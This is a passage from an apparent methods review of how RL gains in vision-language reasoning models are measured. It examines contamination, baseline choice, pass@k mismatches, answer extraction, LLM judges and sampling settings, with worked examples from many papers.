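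The closest experiment corrupts the images but keeps the correct rewards. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on Geometry3K and measured its average accuracy on MathVision, MathVerse, MathVista and We-Math. Accuracy rose from 50.9% to 53.5% with the correct images, 53.2% with blank ones and 54.2% with random ones. The 3B model gained clearly more with correct images (5.0 points) than with blank (2.5) or random ones (2.7). The 7B model's gains therefore didn't depend on learning from the training images. It may have become better at reasoning or at recalling memorized answers, but the experiment cannot show which.

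A better test is to compare gains on original and altered items. In the MMStar results above, where contamination was certain, one pass of LoRA fine-tuning on the test items raised Qwen2-VL's accuracy by 16.4 points on the original items but lowered it by 6.9 points on the altered ones. A paper that reported only the original benchmark would present this as a large improvement.

MathLens allows a similar comparison for actual reasoning training. Vision-R1 gained 7 points more on original geometry diagrams than on redrawn ones. Memorized diagrams explain at most those 7 points, because the model may also have become used to the style of textbook figures without having seen the test items. The redrawn diagrams keep the same answers, so the smaller gain on them could still come partly from memorized problems.

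The most direct way to measure how much of a gain contamination explains is to retrain the model without the overlapping data, as FineVision did for instruction data. A similar experiment for reasoning training would remove the overlap from the reasoning data and compare the gains with and without it. This still wouldn't reveal the effect of items the base model memorized during pretraining, which requires new or altered test items.

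## What the trained model is compared with

Even with clean test items, a reported gain depends on which baseline score the paper subtracts from the trained model's. The model can be compared with several kinds of baseline, and a five-point gain means something different for each.

| Comparator | What a gain over it can show | What else the gain may include |
|---|---|---|
| The base model, re-run by the paper's own team | the effect of the whole training, data and method together | a base score that is too low because the protocol doesn't suit the base model |
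| A score copied from another paper or a leaderboard | roughly where the trained model stands among published models | differences between the two protocols |
| A developer's official instruction-tuned model | whether the new model is more accurate than one that people can already use | differences in pretraining and in the amount of later training |
| A rival method's released model | which of two finished models is more accurate | differences in training data, base model and length of training |
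| A rival method, retrained on the same base model and data | the effect of the method | unequal tuning of the two methods |

A model can therefore have several different gains on a single test, depending on what it is compared with. Xiaomi trained MiMo-VL-7B with SFT and then with RL. According to the *MiMo-VL Technical Report* (2025), the finished model scores 60.4% on MathVision. That is 2.5 points above its SFT version, 22.3 above Qwen2.5-VL-72B and 35.3 above Alibaba's official score for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Only the first difference measures what the RL stage added. On MathVista, the RL stage lowered the score by 0.3 points, although the finished model still leads Qwen2.5-VL-72B by 6.7.

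In *HoneyBee*, a CVPR 2026 paper on training data, Bansal, Sachan and colleagues report two gains for one model. They fine-tuned PLM-3B, an open model from Meta, on their own dataset of worked solutions, and its accuracy on the Vision Only version of MathVerse rose from 18.0% to 42.8%. The gain is 24.8 points over the base model but 7.8 over Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct, which scores 35.0%. Neither gain isolates the effect of the dataset. The larger one includes the effect of learning to write out reasoning about images, which PLM-3B couldn't do before this training, and the smaller one compares models with different pretraining.

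Re-running a rival model doesn't guarantee a fair score. Xiaomi's team measured Qwen2.5-VL-7B at 29.4% on the vision format of MMMU-Pro, while Bansal and colleagues measured it at 37.1%. The SFT version of MiMo-VL-7B scored 39.4%, a lead of 10.0 points over the first figure and 2.3 over the second. Both groups used greedy decoding. Xiaomi got the lower score despite allowing 32,768 tokens per answer, compared with 2,048 for Bansal and colleagues, so the prompt or the method of extracting answers is a likelier cause than the token limit.

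### Low base scores in seven papers

Chandak and colleagues examined seven widely shared 2025 papers on RL for text-only models. They compared the base-model scores in these papers with official scores from the Qwen releases and standardized scores from Hochlehnert and colleagues, without rerunning the models. In most of the seven papers, the base score was much lower than these reference scores. Several trained models scored below the reference scores of their own base models. Chandak and colleagues suspect that the low base scores came from unsuitable prompts and sampling settings, short token limits and missed answers.

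One of the seven is *Spurious Rewards*, the study of random rewards. It reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored about 49% on MATH-500 before training, compared with 64.3% in the standardized evaluation. Starting from the higher score would reduce every gain for this model on this test by about 15 points. The gains in the version of the abstract that Chandak and colleagues quote would fall from 21.4 points to about 6 for random rewards, from 16.4 to about 1 for rewarding answer format, and from 28.8 to about 14 for correct rewards.

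A commenter on the analysis objected that a better protocol might raise the trained model's score too. If it adds d points to the base model and e points to the trained model, then

corrected gain = reported gain + e − d

If e equals d, the gain is unchanged. Chandak and colleagues had an estimate of d but not of e. They replied that re-evaluating every model under one protocol would be ideal, but that as far as they knew the papers had not released the trained models' weights. The commenter settled on a weaker reading of the analysis, that the seven papers give too little evidence for their conclusions but are not shown to be wrong. That reading seems right, since nobody can calculate the corrected gains without e.

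One result weakly suggests that e was smaller than d. Rewarding only the format of the answer raised the score by 16.4 points, about as much as the base model seems to have lost because of the protocol. If the training mainly taught the model to answer in the expected format, a more suitable protocol would help the base model far more than the trained one. But the format reward could also have changed how the model reasons, for example by making it write more code.

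Another problem is that the official Qwen scores come from few-shot prompts, which contain worked examples, while the RL papers may have tested their models without any. Chandak and colleagues accept that comparing the two is not fully fair, but they argue that training which improves reasoning should still beat a few examples in the prompt, which require no training. The 64.3% figure avoids this problem because the standardized evaluation used no examples.

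### Unequal numbers of attempts

Even when the base score is measured correctly, the reported gain can be misleading if the trained model had more attempts at each item. According to Tu and colleagues, papers on text-only models often report pass@k for the trained model but only pass@1 or pass@5 for the base model.

In a hypothetical benchmark of 100 items, the base model always solves 30, never solves another 30, and has a 25% chance per attempt on each of the remaining 40. Training raises that chance to 50% and changes nothing else. If an item counts as solved when at least one of eight attempts succeeds, the base model's expected score is 30 + 40 × (1 − 0.75⁸) = 66.0.

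| | One attempt (pass@1) | Eight attempts (pass@8) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40.0% | 66.0% |
| Trained model | 50.0% | 69.8% |
| Gain | 10.0 | 3.8 |

If a paper compares the trained model's pass@8 with the base model's pass@1, it reports a gain of 29.8 points. The base model would gain 26 of those points with seven more attempts and no training.

When both models get the same number of attempts, the gain is 10.0 points with one attempt and 3.8 with eight. It is smaller with eight because the base model then solves most of the items it can solve at all. Training therefore made the model more reliable on a single attempt but brought few new items within reach. Tu and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against the number of attempts, k, for both models. Comparing avg@8 with pass@1 doesn't cause the same distortion.

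Wang and colleagues compared the multimodal model Qwen2.5-VL-7B before and after training with PSO, allowing both versions the same number of attempts, up to 128. They report that the gap in pass@k widens with k on MMBench and MMStar, and take this as evidence that PSO improves the model's whole range of reasoning paths. On MMStar's four-option items, however, random guessing would almost always hit the right option within 128 attempts. A model fails such an item only if it keeps repeating the same wrong answers, so part of the gap could come from more varied answers after training.

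### Vision-R1 retrained on the same data

Most papers that propose a training method also use their own training data, so a lead over a competitor's released model combines the effects of the method and the data. Vision-SR1 is a useful example because Li and colleagues, who proposed it, also retrained a competing model.

Li and colleagues' method makes the model write a description of the image before it reasons and answers. The model then tries to answer the question again from the description alone. If it succeeds, the description earns a reward in addition to the usual one for a correct answer. They compare this method with Vision-R1, which has no reward for describing the image. Vision-R1's developers had trained it only on mathematics. Because Li and colleagues also test general visual understanding, they retrained Vision-R1 on their own 47,000 examples, which cover mathematics, science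 and general visual questions, to make the comparison fair.

| 7B model | MMMU-Pro | MMMU | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-R1 as released | 34.9 | 42.8 | 44.5 |
| Vision-R1 retrained on the 47,000 examples | 39.8 | 51.8 | 50.7 |
| Vision-SR1 | 40.7 | 52.2 | 52.2 |

Vision-SR1 leads the released Vision-R1 by 7.7 points on average but the retrained one by only 1.5, so retraining removed about four fifths of the lead. Most of this reduction was probably due to the data, although retraining also replaced the original training setup with that of Li and colleagues. Li and colleagues also give averages for a set of eight tests, on which both models score much higher (58.8 for Vision-SR1 and 57.4 for the retrained Vision-R1) but the lead is almost the same, at 1.4 points.

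To isolate the effect of the new reward, Li and colleagues removed it and kept the format with a separate description. The 7B model's average over the seven tests fell from 52.2 to 50.3. More than half of that loss came from VisNumBench, a test of number sense, where the score fell from 43.5 to 35.7. On the other six tests, the average loss was 0.8 points. On MMMU-Pro, the model without the reward scored 2.1 points higher.

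Training on the same data also takes more computing time with Vision-SR1 than with standard GRPO. In Li and colleagues' example, 20 training steps take about 13 hours with Vision-SR1 and 10.5 with standard GRPO. In the same time, Vision-R1 could have trained for about 24% more steps, which might or might not have narrowed the remaining gap.

Wang and colleagues' comparison has a similar imbalance. They first trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with SFT and GRPO, then continued with PSO on the same dataset. Its score rose from 67.5 to 69.5 and then to 70.8 on MathVista, and from 57.4 to 58.7 and then to 60.9 on MMMU. The PSO step adds more training as well as a new method. Their simplified versions of PSO, which also continued from the GRPO model, provide a partial check. These scored between 68.9 and 70.0 on MathVista and between 58.9 and 59.2 on MMMU, so extra training alone probably explains little of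 the MMMU gain. But on MathVista, the best simplified version scored within 0.8 points of the full method.

Some papers deliberately change the method and the data together. *VisPlay* (2026) improves a model without labeled data and compares it with one trained with GRPO on the Vision-47K dataset. This comparison can show whether the new approach is a practical substitute for training on labeled examples, but not which algorithm would do better on the same questions.

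### The base scores in the Vision-SR1 paper

The gains that Li and colleagues report over the base models depend on how well they measured those models, and some of their base scores are far from the ones published elsewhere. Those scores don't affect the comparison with the retrained Vision-R1.

Li and colleagues list MiMo-VL-7B at 45.6% on MMMU and 21.6% on MathVision. Xiaomi reports 64.6% and 57.9%, which are 19 and 36 points higher, for the SFT version, the weaker of its two released models on these tests. If further training raised the MathVision score by 30 points from Li and colleagues' starting figure, the result would still be below Xiaomi's score for the model without that training. The low scores may come from answers that were cut off or missed. MiMo-VL-7B writes about 2,500 tokens per MMMU question on average, so a token limit that suits other 7B models could cut off many of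 its answers.

Their MathVision base score for Qwen2.5-VL-3B is 40.4%, far above Alibaba's 21.2%. After training with Vision-SR1, the 3B model scores 38.5% in one of their tables and 29.3% in another. These scores are 2 and 11 points below their own base score, but 17 and 8 points above Alibaba's. It is unclear from the scores which comparison is closer to the truth, because the protocols differ and the same trained model has two scores.

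### HoneyBee: the same method with different data

Bansal and colleagues kept the training method fixed and changed the data. An earlier version of their paper, *HoneyBee* (2025), explains why. Datasets such as LLaVA-CoT and R1-OneVision differ in their questions, in the teacher model that wrote the solutions and in how their developers filtered the data, so it was unclear which difference had helped the models trained on them.

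To compare only the questions and images, the team took at most 50,000 examples from each of six datasets and removed images that matched test images. A single teacher model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, wrote new solutions for all the examples. The team then trained PLM-3B and PLM-8B on each dataset with SFT and tested every model with the same prompt and greedy decoding. The table shows the average accuracy across MathVerse, MathVista, MathVision, MMMU-Pro and We-Math.

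| Source of questions and images | PLM-3B | PLM-8B | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 38.8 | 41.3 | 40.1 |
| Math-LLaVA | 36.3 | 39.2 | 37.7 |
| R1-OneVision | 35.7 | 38.8 | 37.3 |
| ThinkLite-VL-Hard | 34.6 | 39.5 | 37.1 |
| LLaVA-CoT | 34.6 | 37.9 | 36.3 |
| MMK12 | 34.6 | 37.3 | 36.0 |

The best and worst sources are 4.1 points apart, which the paper also reports as a relative gap of 11.4 "percentage points." By comparison, Vision-SR1 beat the retrained Vision-R1 by 1.5 points, though on other models and tests. A new method trained on ViRL could therefore appear to beat an older one trained on MMK12 even if the two were equally good.

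ViRL ranks first with both models, but ThinkLite-VL-Hard ties for last with the 3B model and ranks second with the 8B model. The sets may also differ in size, because a cap of 50,000 leaves smaller sets unchanged. ViRL has only about 39,000 problems, so size can't explain its first place. Size could partly explain a smaller set's lower accuracy, because accuracy in the same study rose with the amount of data.

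Changes to a single dataset had even larger effects. ViRL's average was 40.1 before any changes. Adding text-only reasoning problems raised it to 43.1, and putting a description of the image before each solution raised it to 41.4. Rewriting the questions to have ten answer options lowered it to 34.6. Removing the questions that the teacher could answer without the image lowered it to 36.5, although this also left fewer examples to train on.

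The team later trained PLM-3B on all 2.5 million examples in the HoneyBee dataset and then applied GRPO. The resulting model averages 46.2 on the same five tests, 3.9 points above OpenVLThinker-v1.2-3B, a rival model trained with both SFT and RL. But the HoneyBee model already averaged 44.3 before GRPO, so about half of the lead existed before the RL stage.

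## How answers are read from the model's output

Missed answers are one of the causes that Chandak and colleagues suspected behind the low base scores in the papers they examined. If an evaluation never accepts a wrong answer, then

score = share of questions answered correctly × share of those answers that the evaluation recognizes

Suppose a model answers 60% of the questions correctly both before and after training. If the evaluation recognizes half of the base model's correct answers and 90% of the trained model's, the scores are 30% and 54%. The reported gain is 24 points, although the share of correct answers has not changed.

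### Three ways to mark an answer

The table uses the triangle problem from the first section, where the correct answer is 10. For each method, the last column gives an example of a correct answer that it might miss.

| Method | How it works | Correct answer it might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern | looks for the answer in a set place, such as a box, and compares the text with the key | "The missing side is 10," without a box |
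| Mathematical equivalence check | reads the answer as a mathematical expression and tests whether it equals the key, so 20/2 counts as 10 | a box containing "10 by Pythagoras," which the program can't parse |
| LLM judge | a language model reads the question, the key and the response and decides whether the answer is correct | "10," if the key is "10 cm" and the judge's instructions require matching units |

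Evaluators often combine these methods. VLMEvalKit, a widely used evaluation toolkit, first applies fixed rules to multiple-choice answers. According to *dFlowGRPO* (2026), the toolkit calls an LLM only if the rules fail, and asks it which option is closest to the model's answer. Methods can also differ within one results table. *From Visual Affinity to Learning Credit in Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an LLM judge for MathVerse and MathVision and fixed rules for MMMU and We-Math. For MathVista, it uses an LLM to extract the answer and a program to compare it with the correct answer.

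How often fixed patterns fail to find an answer varies widely with the model and the test. In tests of text-only models, *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) found no readable answer in 97.6% of the outputs of the smallest EuroLLM model on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, but found one in every output of the 9B version. For the 3B Llama-3 model, the patterns failed on 5.2% of outputs on the easier ARC questions and 47.4% on MMLU-Pro, a harder test of general knowledge. Equivalence checks have trouble with unusual notation. The check in *SLMJury* (2026) could read at least 99% of responses for most combinations of model and dataset, but only 93.8% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to 5,000 mathematics problems.

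An extractor can also return something that the model didn't give as its final answer. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applied five sets of extraction rules to the output of text-only reasoning models. In one output, Qwen3-32B had put the text of its chosen option in a box instead of the option's letter. One rule found nothing, and another picked up an answer from the middle of the reasoning. A third took the last single capital letter, a C that was a unit of measurement in the option's text.

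The choice of rule also changed how the models ranked. Under the strictest rule, Qwen3-8B scored higher than the 14B and 32B versions. Jo and colleagues then gave each model its own reasoning again, followed by the word "Answer:", and had it state a final answer. Each model scored 1.2 to 5.0 points higher than under its best rule, and the three Qwen3 models ranked in order of size. This method is more lenient than an extractor because the extra step can produce an answer that the original output never stated.

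### How much of a gain is answer format

*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) examines pairs of released text-only models to find out how much extraction contributes to gains from RLVR. Each pair consists of a base model and a model trained from it with RLVR, without SFT in between. The main result covers four pairs of 7B models, tested on multiple-choice questions outside the training domain from ARC-Challenge, MMLU-Pro and MMLU (an older test of general knowledge).

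Lyu generated the outputs once and scored them twice, first with extractors copied from public code and then with a "fixed extractor" that reads a clearly stated answer whether it is in a box or in the text. On a question about a runner's average speed, Qwen2.5-7B ends its response with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s," while its RL-trained successor puts B in a box. Both answers are correct, but an extractor that looks only for a box gives the base model no credit.

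From the two sets of scores, Lyu calculates:

reported gain = accuracy(RL model, public extractor) − accuracy(base model, public extractor)

gain in answers = accuracy(RL model, fixed extractor) − accuracy(base model, fixed extractor)

format gain = reported gain − gain in answers

format share = format gain / reported gain

For this pair of models on 500 ARC-Challenge questions, the measured gain is 30.6 points with the box-only extractor and 9.8 points with the fixed extractor on the same outputs. The format gain is therefore 20.8 points, and the format share is 68%.

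The main result combines 46 such comparisons, which differ in model pair, benchmark, prompt or public extractor. The average reported gain is 22.5 points, and the average gain in answers is 4.0 points. The format share, which is the sum of the format gains divided by the sum of the reported gains, is 82%, with a 95% interval of 77% to 87%.

The format gain from box-only extractors arises because RL training changes where the models write their answers. Among the out-of-domain multiple-choice outputs that the fixed extractor could read, 26.6% of the base models' outputs contained a box, compared with 58.3% of the RL models'. On free-form mathematics problems, which are close to what the models trained on, both kinds of model boxed almost every answer, so the format gain was close to zero.

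Since the fixed extractor could favor one kind of model, Lyu also had two LLMs read 2,720 of the responses, with a third settling disagreements. They saw the question and the response, but not the answer key or which model had written the response. Their readings give a format share of 77%. The sample is too small to show whether this differs from 82%, and no human checked the responses.

The size of the gain depends heavily on the extractor. The next table shows the results of five extractors on the same 500 pairs of outputs from the example above.

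| Extractor | Where it looks | Gain from RL |
|---|---|---|
| MATH evaluation code | last box only | +30.6 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | last box only | +30.6 |
| Lyu's fixed extractor | box, then answers stated in the text | +9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | box, then letters in the text | +1.0 |
| simple-evals | a line beginning with "Answer:" | −1.8 |

Even a 9.8-point gap is probably too high for this pair. The fixed extractor found no answer in 56 of the base model's outputs but in only 7 of the RL model's. The Qwen2.5-Math extractor found the correct answer in 43 of those 56, usually because the model had written out the whole option on its own line. With the LLM readers, both models scored 90% on a sample of 80 questions.

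The 82% is not an estimate of how much of the published gains is due to format. Lyu paired the box-reading extractors with these benchmarks, a pairing not found in the extractors' own repositories. The format share falls to 56% with the Qwen2.5-Math extractor, which also reads letters in the text. SimpleRL-Zoo, the source of three of the four RL models, describes an evaluation script based on that extractor's code. The main result also includes only comparisons with a clearly positive reported gain, and the share falls to 75% if all comparisons with a nonzero gain are included. Three pairs based on Qwen models supply 98.5% of the total gain.

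The result also didn't hold for the one larger pair with enough data. For Qwen2.5-32B and an RL model trained from it with DAPO, the format share was 2.1%, with an interval from −18.5% to 19.9%. The base model already boxed nearly every answer when prompted to, and the RL model rarely used a box without being prompted. One pair isn't enough to tell whether the different result came from model size, the training recipe or the base model.

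### An MMMU score of 8.9% or 55.1%

Lyu tested only text models, but multimodal training can produce the same shift in format because it often rewards the format directly. *SSL-R1* (2026) adds 0.2 to the reward if the model marks its reasoning with tags and puts its final answer in a box. *Infi-MMR* (2025) gives no accuracy reward for a correct answer unless the format is right. *dFlowGRPO* reports that fixed rules could read more of its RL-trained model's answers on ScienceQA.

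The largest documented extraction error for a multimodal model is in *Learning to Look*, by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026). They evaluated Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct on 425 MMMU questions using VLMEvalKit without an LLM judge, so the toolkit marked a response wrong whenever its rules found no answer. The model wrote out its reasoning at length, and the rules failed on most of its responses, so the model scored only 8.9%.

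Zhao and colleagues then rescored the saved outputs with a fixed sequence of rules. For multiple-choice questions, the rules check for the last explicit answer phrase, then an option letter in bold, then an option in the last line, and then the text of exactly one option near the end. The number of answers marked correct rose from about 38 to 234, for a score of 55.1%. By this scoring, the default rules had missed at least five of every six correct answers.

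Under the new rules, the model scored 56.5% after ordinary SFT, a gain of 1.4 points. The default rules could have shown a gain of more than 40 points if the SFT version had written short answers that those rules could read. This is only a possibility, because Zhao and colleagues report the default score only for the original model.

Smaller errors of this kind are probably common. *MedVision* (2025), a benchmark for measurements in medical images, initially accepted answers only inside a specific pair of tags. This rule rejected 7.8% to 21.0% of responses, depending on the task, and most of the rejected responses contained a complete answer in another format. *MedVision* now uses an LLM to find the answer in the rejected responses. The LLM isn't given the image or the answer key, so it can't choose an answer based on whether it is correct.

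Extraction may also help explain the two very different MathVerse gains from plain GRPO in the first section. The papers' base scores differed much more than their scores after training. An extractor that missed many of the base model's answers but few of the trained model's could cause this, but only rescoring the original outputs could confirm it.

### Models for which extraction matters little

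Degtiarev and colleagues audited MMStar for questions that models answer equally well without the image. When they replaced the LLM judge with exact matching of option letters, the share of such questions fell only from 20.2% to 19.8%. The two methods scored every answer from InternVL3-8B and Ristretto-3B identically, and all 229 differences came from gpt-5-nano.

The audit's conclusions about the benchmark therefore hold with either method, but a comparison between these models might not. When gpt-5-nano had the images, exact matching couldn't read 10.3% of its answers. Counting them all as wrong could lower its score by up to 10 points while leaving the other two scores unchanged.

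Dang, Vo and colleagues (2025) measured how often their rules for extracting answers found a valid option in models' responses to *VMMU*, a benchmark of 2,548 Vietnamese exam questions with images. The average was 99.3% for five proprietary models and 95.1% for ten open ones. They conclude that answer format explains little of the models' failures. This is convincing for most of the models, since the open models' average score on the benchmark was only 37%.

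The exception is Llama-4-Maverick, with an extraction rate of 77.1%. It scored 38.4%, almost 11 points below Llama-4-Scout, whose extraction rate was 94.5%. Extraction could account for most of this gap. If the answers that were not extracted were counted as wrong but were actually correct as often as the rest, extracting every answer would raise the scores to about 50% for Maverick and 52% for Scout.

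An average extraction rate of 95% may also be too low for measuring a gain of two or three points. If the base model's rate is 95% and the trained model's is 100%, that difference alone could produce such a gain. Neither of these two studies compares a model before and after training, so they don't show whether training changes the rate.

### Errors that LLM judges add

An LLM judge can read answers in almost any format, which is a large advantage for free-form responses. *VISTAQA* (2026) compared marking methods with human decisions on 250 responses, about half of them correct, to questions about images. Exact matching agreed with the humans on only 52% of the responses, no better than chance.

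But judges make mistakes in both directions. If a is a model's true accuracy, s the share of correct answers that the judge accepts and f the share of wrong answers it accepts, then

score = a × s + (1 − a) × f

If the judge accepts the same share of correct answers (s) and the same share of wrong answers (f) for both models, the measured gain is (s − f) times the true gain. A judge that accepts 95% of correct answers and 3% of wrong ones would turn a true gain of 10 points into 9.2. The larger risk is that training changes s. If both models are right on half the questions, but the judge accepts 90% of the base model's correct answers and 97% of the trained model's because they are easier to read, this adds 3.5 points to the measured gain.

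Judges also differ in leniency, even between versions of the same model. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark with 820 tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, had five LLMs judge the same responses. Its statistical model separates each judge's leniency from task difficulty and the tested models' ability. Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient judge, while the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash was among the stricter ones. They differed by 0.86 on a logit scale, roughly the gap between scores of 70% and 50%. A paper that names its judge only as "Gemini Flash" therefore leaves out the version, which readers need to compare its scores with others.

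The judge's size and instructions matter too. In *TestHallVQA* (2026), a test based on science exams, every judge except the smallest, Qwen3-8B, agreed well with two human markers. The paper attributes this agreement to its detailed marking instructions. Instructions can also make a judge stricter. *From Visual Affinity to Learning Credit in Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* tells its judge to require matching units but ignore differences in spacing and notation.

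On visual mathematics, measured disagreement between judges is small. Zhang, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Bee*, scored their 8B vision-language model with two judges, before and after its RL stage. Their usual judge was Qwen3-32B, but because their own model is built on a Qwen model, they also used GLM-4.5, which is from another family, to check for bias. The gains in the table are calculated from their scores.

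| Benchmark | Gain from RL, Qwen judge | Gain from RL, GLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| MathVerse, Vision Only | +5.1 | +5.4 |
| We-Math | +4.8 | +5.2 |
| LogicVista | +4.5 | +4.7 |
| MathVision | +3.2 | +2.6 |
| MathVista | +2.8 | +2.7 |
| DynaMath, worst case | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| DocVQA (document questions) | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| MMVet (open-ended questions) | +0.6 | −1.3 |

On the six mathematics and logic tests, the judges' scores for the same model differ by at most 0.8 points, and the gains by at most 0.6. On DocVQA, the GLM judge scores the model 3.6 points lower both before and after RL, so the gain is the same. On MMVet, however, it scores the model 1.7 points higher before RL and 0.2 points lower after it, which turns the gain into a loss.

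*VisionPsy-Nano* (2026) found even less disagreement on MathVista. Three judges scored its model at 48.9, 48.9 and 49.0, and a competitor at 42.2, 42.3 and 42.3. Most MathVista answers are numbers or multiple-choice options, so judges have little to interpret. Longer mathematical answers are probably harder to mark. In *WirelessMathBench-XL* (2025), a text-only benchmark, three judges' agreement rates differed by up to 25.3 points on open-form answers that fixed rules couldn't settle, although the order of the leading models stayed the same.

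Judges that agree closely can still be wrong, because they can share the same errors. But for short answers to visual mathematics problems, choosing between two capable judges seems to matter much less than choosing between a judge and a narrow pattern.

### Whether a format gain is a real gain

Better formatting can reasonably be counted as progress. If a prompt specifies a boxed answer, a model that leaves out the box has failed part of the task. Software that passes the answer to another program also needs to find it reliably.

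But papers on multimodal reasoning models usually present their gains as better reasoning, and a gain from formatting is weak evidence of better reasoning. In Lyu's example, applying the Qwen2.5-Math extractor to the base model's existing outputs recovers nearly all of the apparent gain without any training. The argument from instruction-following also fails when the prompt doesn't ask for the format that the extractor requires.

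The same training run can improve both formatting and reasoning. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) tracked three measures while training a small text-only model on mathematics. Strict accuracy requires a correct answer in the trained format, lenient accuracy requires only a correct answer, and the tag rate is the share of outputs in the trained format. A short RL run raised strict accuracy and the tag rate a lot, but lenient accuracy much less.

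They could largely reproduce this effect without training the base model, by strengthening a few internal features that mostly relate to formatting and the layout of reasoning steps. This raised strict accuracy from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the RL-trained model's 17.5%. When they continued the RL training for 2,000 steps, however, the answers themselves improved, and lenient accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. The percentages are consistent with a test of only 120 problems, in which case this gain is 13 more correct answers.

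Some gains are hard to assign to either category. In a pilot with another prompt, Lyu found that 45.2% of a base model's outputs contained no readable answer, compared with 24.2% for its RL-trained successor. When the outputs contained one, the two models were almost equally accurate, at 55.8% and 56.7%. The RL model had mainly become better at reaching a stated answer. This is more useful than moving an answer into a box, because the base model often gives the user no answer at all, but it doesn't show that the RL model has more knowledge or makes fewer mistakes when it answers.

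## Sampling settings, prompts, software and hardware

The same model can give different answers when the evaluator changes the temperature, prompt, token limit, software version or GPU, so its score can vary even if every answer is read correctly. Some of these changes move the score by more than a typical reported gain.

### How temperature and top-p work

At each step, a language model gives every possible next token i a raw score z_i. The software turns these scores into probabilities:

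p_i = exp(z_i / T) / (sum of exp(z_j / T) over all tokens j)

Sampling favors the most likely token when the temperature T is low, and raising T makes the probabilities more even. The top-p setting then removes unlikely tokens. The software adds up the probabilities, starting with the highest, until the total reaches p. It then drops all other tokens and rescales the probabilities of the ones it kept.

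In the triangle problem from the first section, suppose that a model has written "Side AB is the" and that only three tokens can follow:

| Setting | "hypotenuse" | "longest" | "shortest" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1.0 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| Temperature 2.0 | 47% | 33% | 19% |
| Temperature 1.0, top-p 0.8 | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| Temperature 0 (greedy) | 100% | 0% | 0% |

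Only "shortest" leads to a wrong answer. If a solution contained ten such choices and the model never corrected itself, it would avoid every bad token 35% of the time at temperature 1.0 and 80% at 0.5.

A low temperature doesn't always improve accuracy, because the most probable token can be the wrong one. Suppose model A gives 40% to a token that leads to the right answer and 30% to each of two that lead to wrong answers. Model B gives 40% to a token that leads to a wrong answer and 30% to each of two that lead to the right one. With greedy decoding, A is always right and B is always wrong. At temperature 1.0, A is right 40% of the time and B 60%. They tie at a temperature of about 0.4. The ranking changes because greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while sampling can also pick the others.

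### Greedy decoding and sampling on visual benchmarks

Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection Anchors for Propagation-Aware Visual Retention in Long-Chain Multimodal Reasoning*, measured how much decoding settings affect a multimodal model's scores. They trained one copy of Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct with GRPO and another with their own method, RAPO, which concentrates training on tokens where the model is uncertain. They tested the original model and both trained versions on six visual benchmarks, once with greedy decoding and once with avg@8 at temperature 1.0.

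| Model | Average, greedy | Average, temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 27.2 | 37.2 |
| GRPO | 27.9 | 40.8 |
| RAPO | 31.4 | 43.0 |

GRPO gains 0.6 points with greedy decoding and 3.6 with sampling. Someone who tested only with greedy decoding would conclude that GRPO barely works on this model. On MathVision, the base model leads by 1.6 points under greedy decoding, but GRPO leads by 1.0 under sampling. The scores are consistent with the small split of 304 items, so these leads are only about five and three items, and chance could explain the reversal.

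The difference between the two columns is larger than any of the gains. If a paper compared GRPO's sampled score with the base model's greedy score, it would report a gain of more than 13 points, but 9.9 of those points would come from the change in decoding. One possible reason for such a surprisingly large difference is that small models sometimes get stuck repeating themselves under greedy decoding and never reach an answer.

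Sampling does not always improve results. *MI-CXR* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning over series of chest X-rays, found no systematic improvement at temperature 0.7, and accuracy in locating events in time became worse or less stable. The best temperature can also depend on the model. In *Assessing Visual Privacy Risks in Multimodal AI* (2025), a test of recognizing private information in pictures, DeepSeek-VL's score fell from 20% to 12% when the temperature rose from 0.1 to 1.0, while Qwen-VL's stayed the same. Using the same temperature for every model can therefore still favor one of them.

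### Sensitivity tests on text models

The broadest tests of these settings cover text-only models. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters on AIME 2024 (30 problems), AMC 2023 (40 problems) and MATH-500. They changed one setting at a time and averaged several runs for each value, usually ten on AIME and AMC.

| What they changed | Values | Largest difference in accuracy |
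|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with top-p at 0.9 | 15 points |
| Top-p | 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with temperature at 0.8 | 8 points |
| Computing cluster | five clusters with different GPUs and memory | 8 points |
| Evaluation toolkit | lighteval and evalchemy | 4.5 points |

Higher temperatures gave better peak accuracy but less stable results. Higher top-p values generally improved accuracy without making it less stable.

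Part of each difference is due to chance. Single runs of one model on AIME 2024 typically have a standard deviation of about 5 points, so an average of ten runs has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Even if temperature had no effect, the best and worst of eleven such averages would differ by about 5 points. For five clusters, the difference would be nearly 4 points. The table also shows the largest difference for any model, which increases the part due to chance. The 15-point difference for temperature is too large to be due to chance alone, but the 8-point differences for top-p and for clusters are weaker evidence of a real effect.

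The toolkit result is weaker still. Of the two models tested on AIME 2024, R1-Distill-1.5B scored 26.6% with both lighteval and evalchemy, while s1.1-7B scored 22.2% with lighteval and 17.7% with evalchemy. Over three runs of 30 problems each, that gap is four answers out of 90. Hochlehnert and colleagues describe toolkit differences as generally 1 to 2 points, smaller than this one but enough to reorder models with similar scores.

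One recommendation is to tune temperature and top-p separately for each model. This is fairer than running one model with settings that suit another, but only if the tuning uses questions outside the test set. Picking the best of eleven temperatures on AIME 2024 itself would raise a model's score by about 2.5 points through luck alone.

#### Prompt templates

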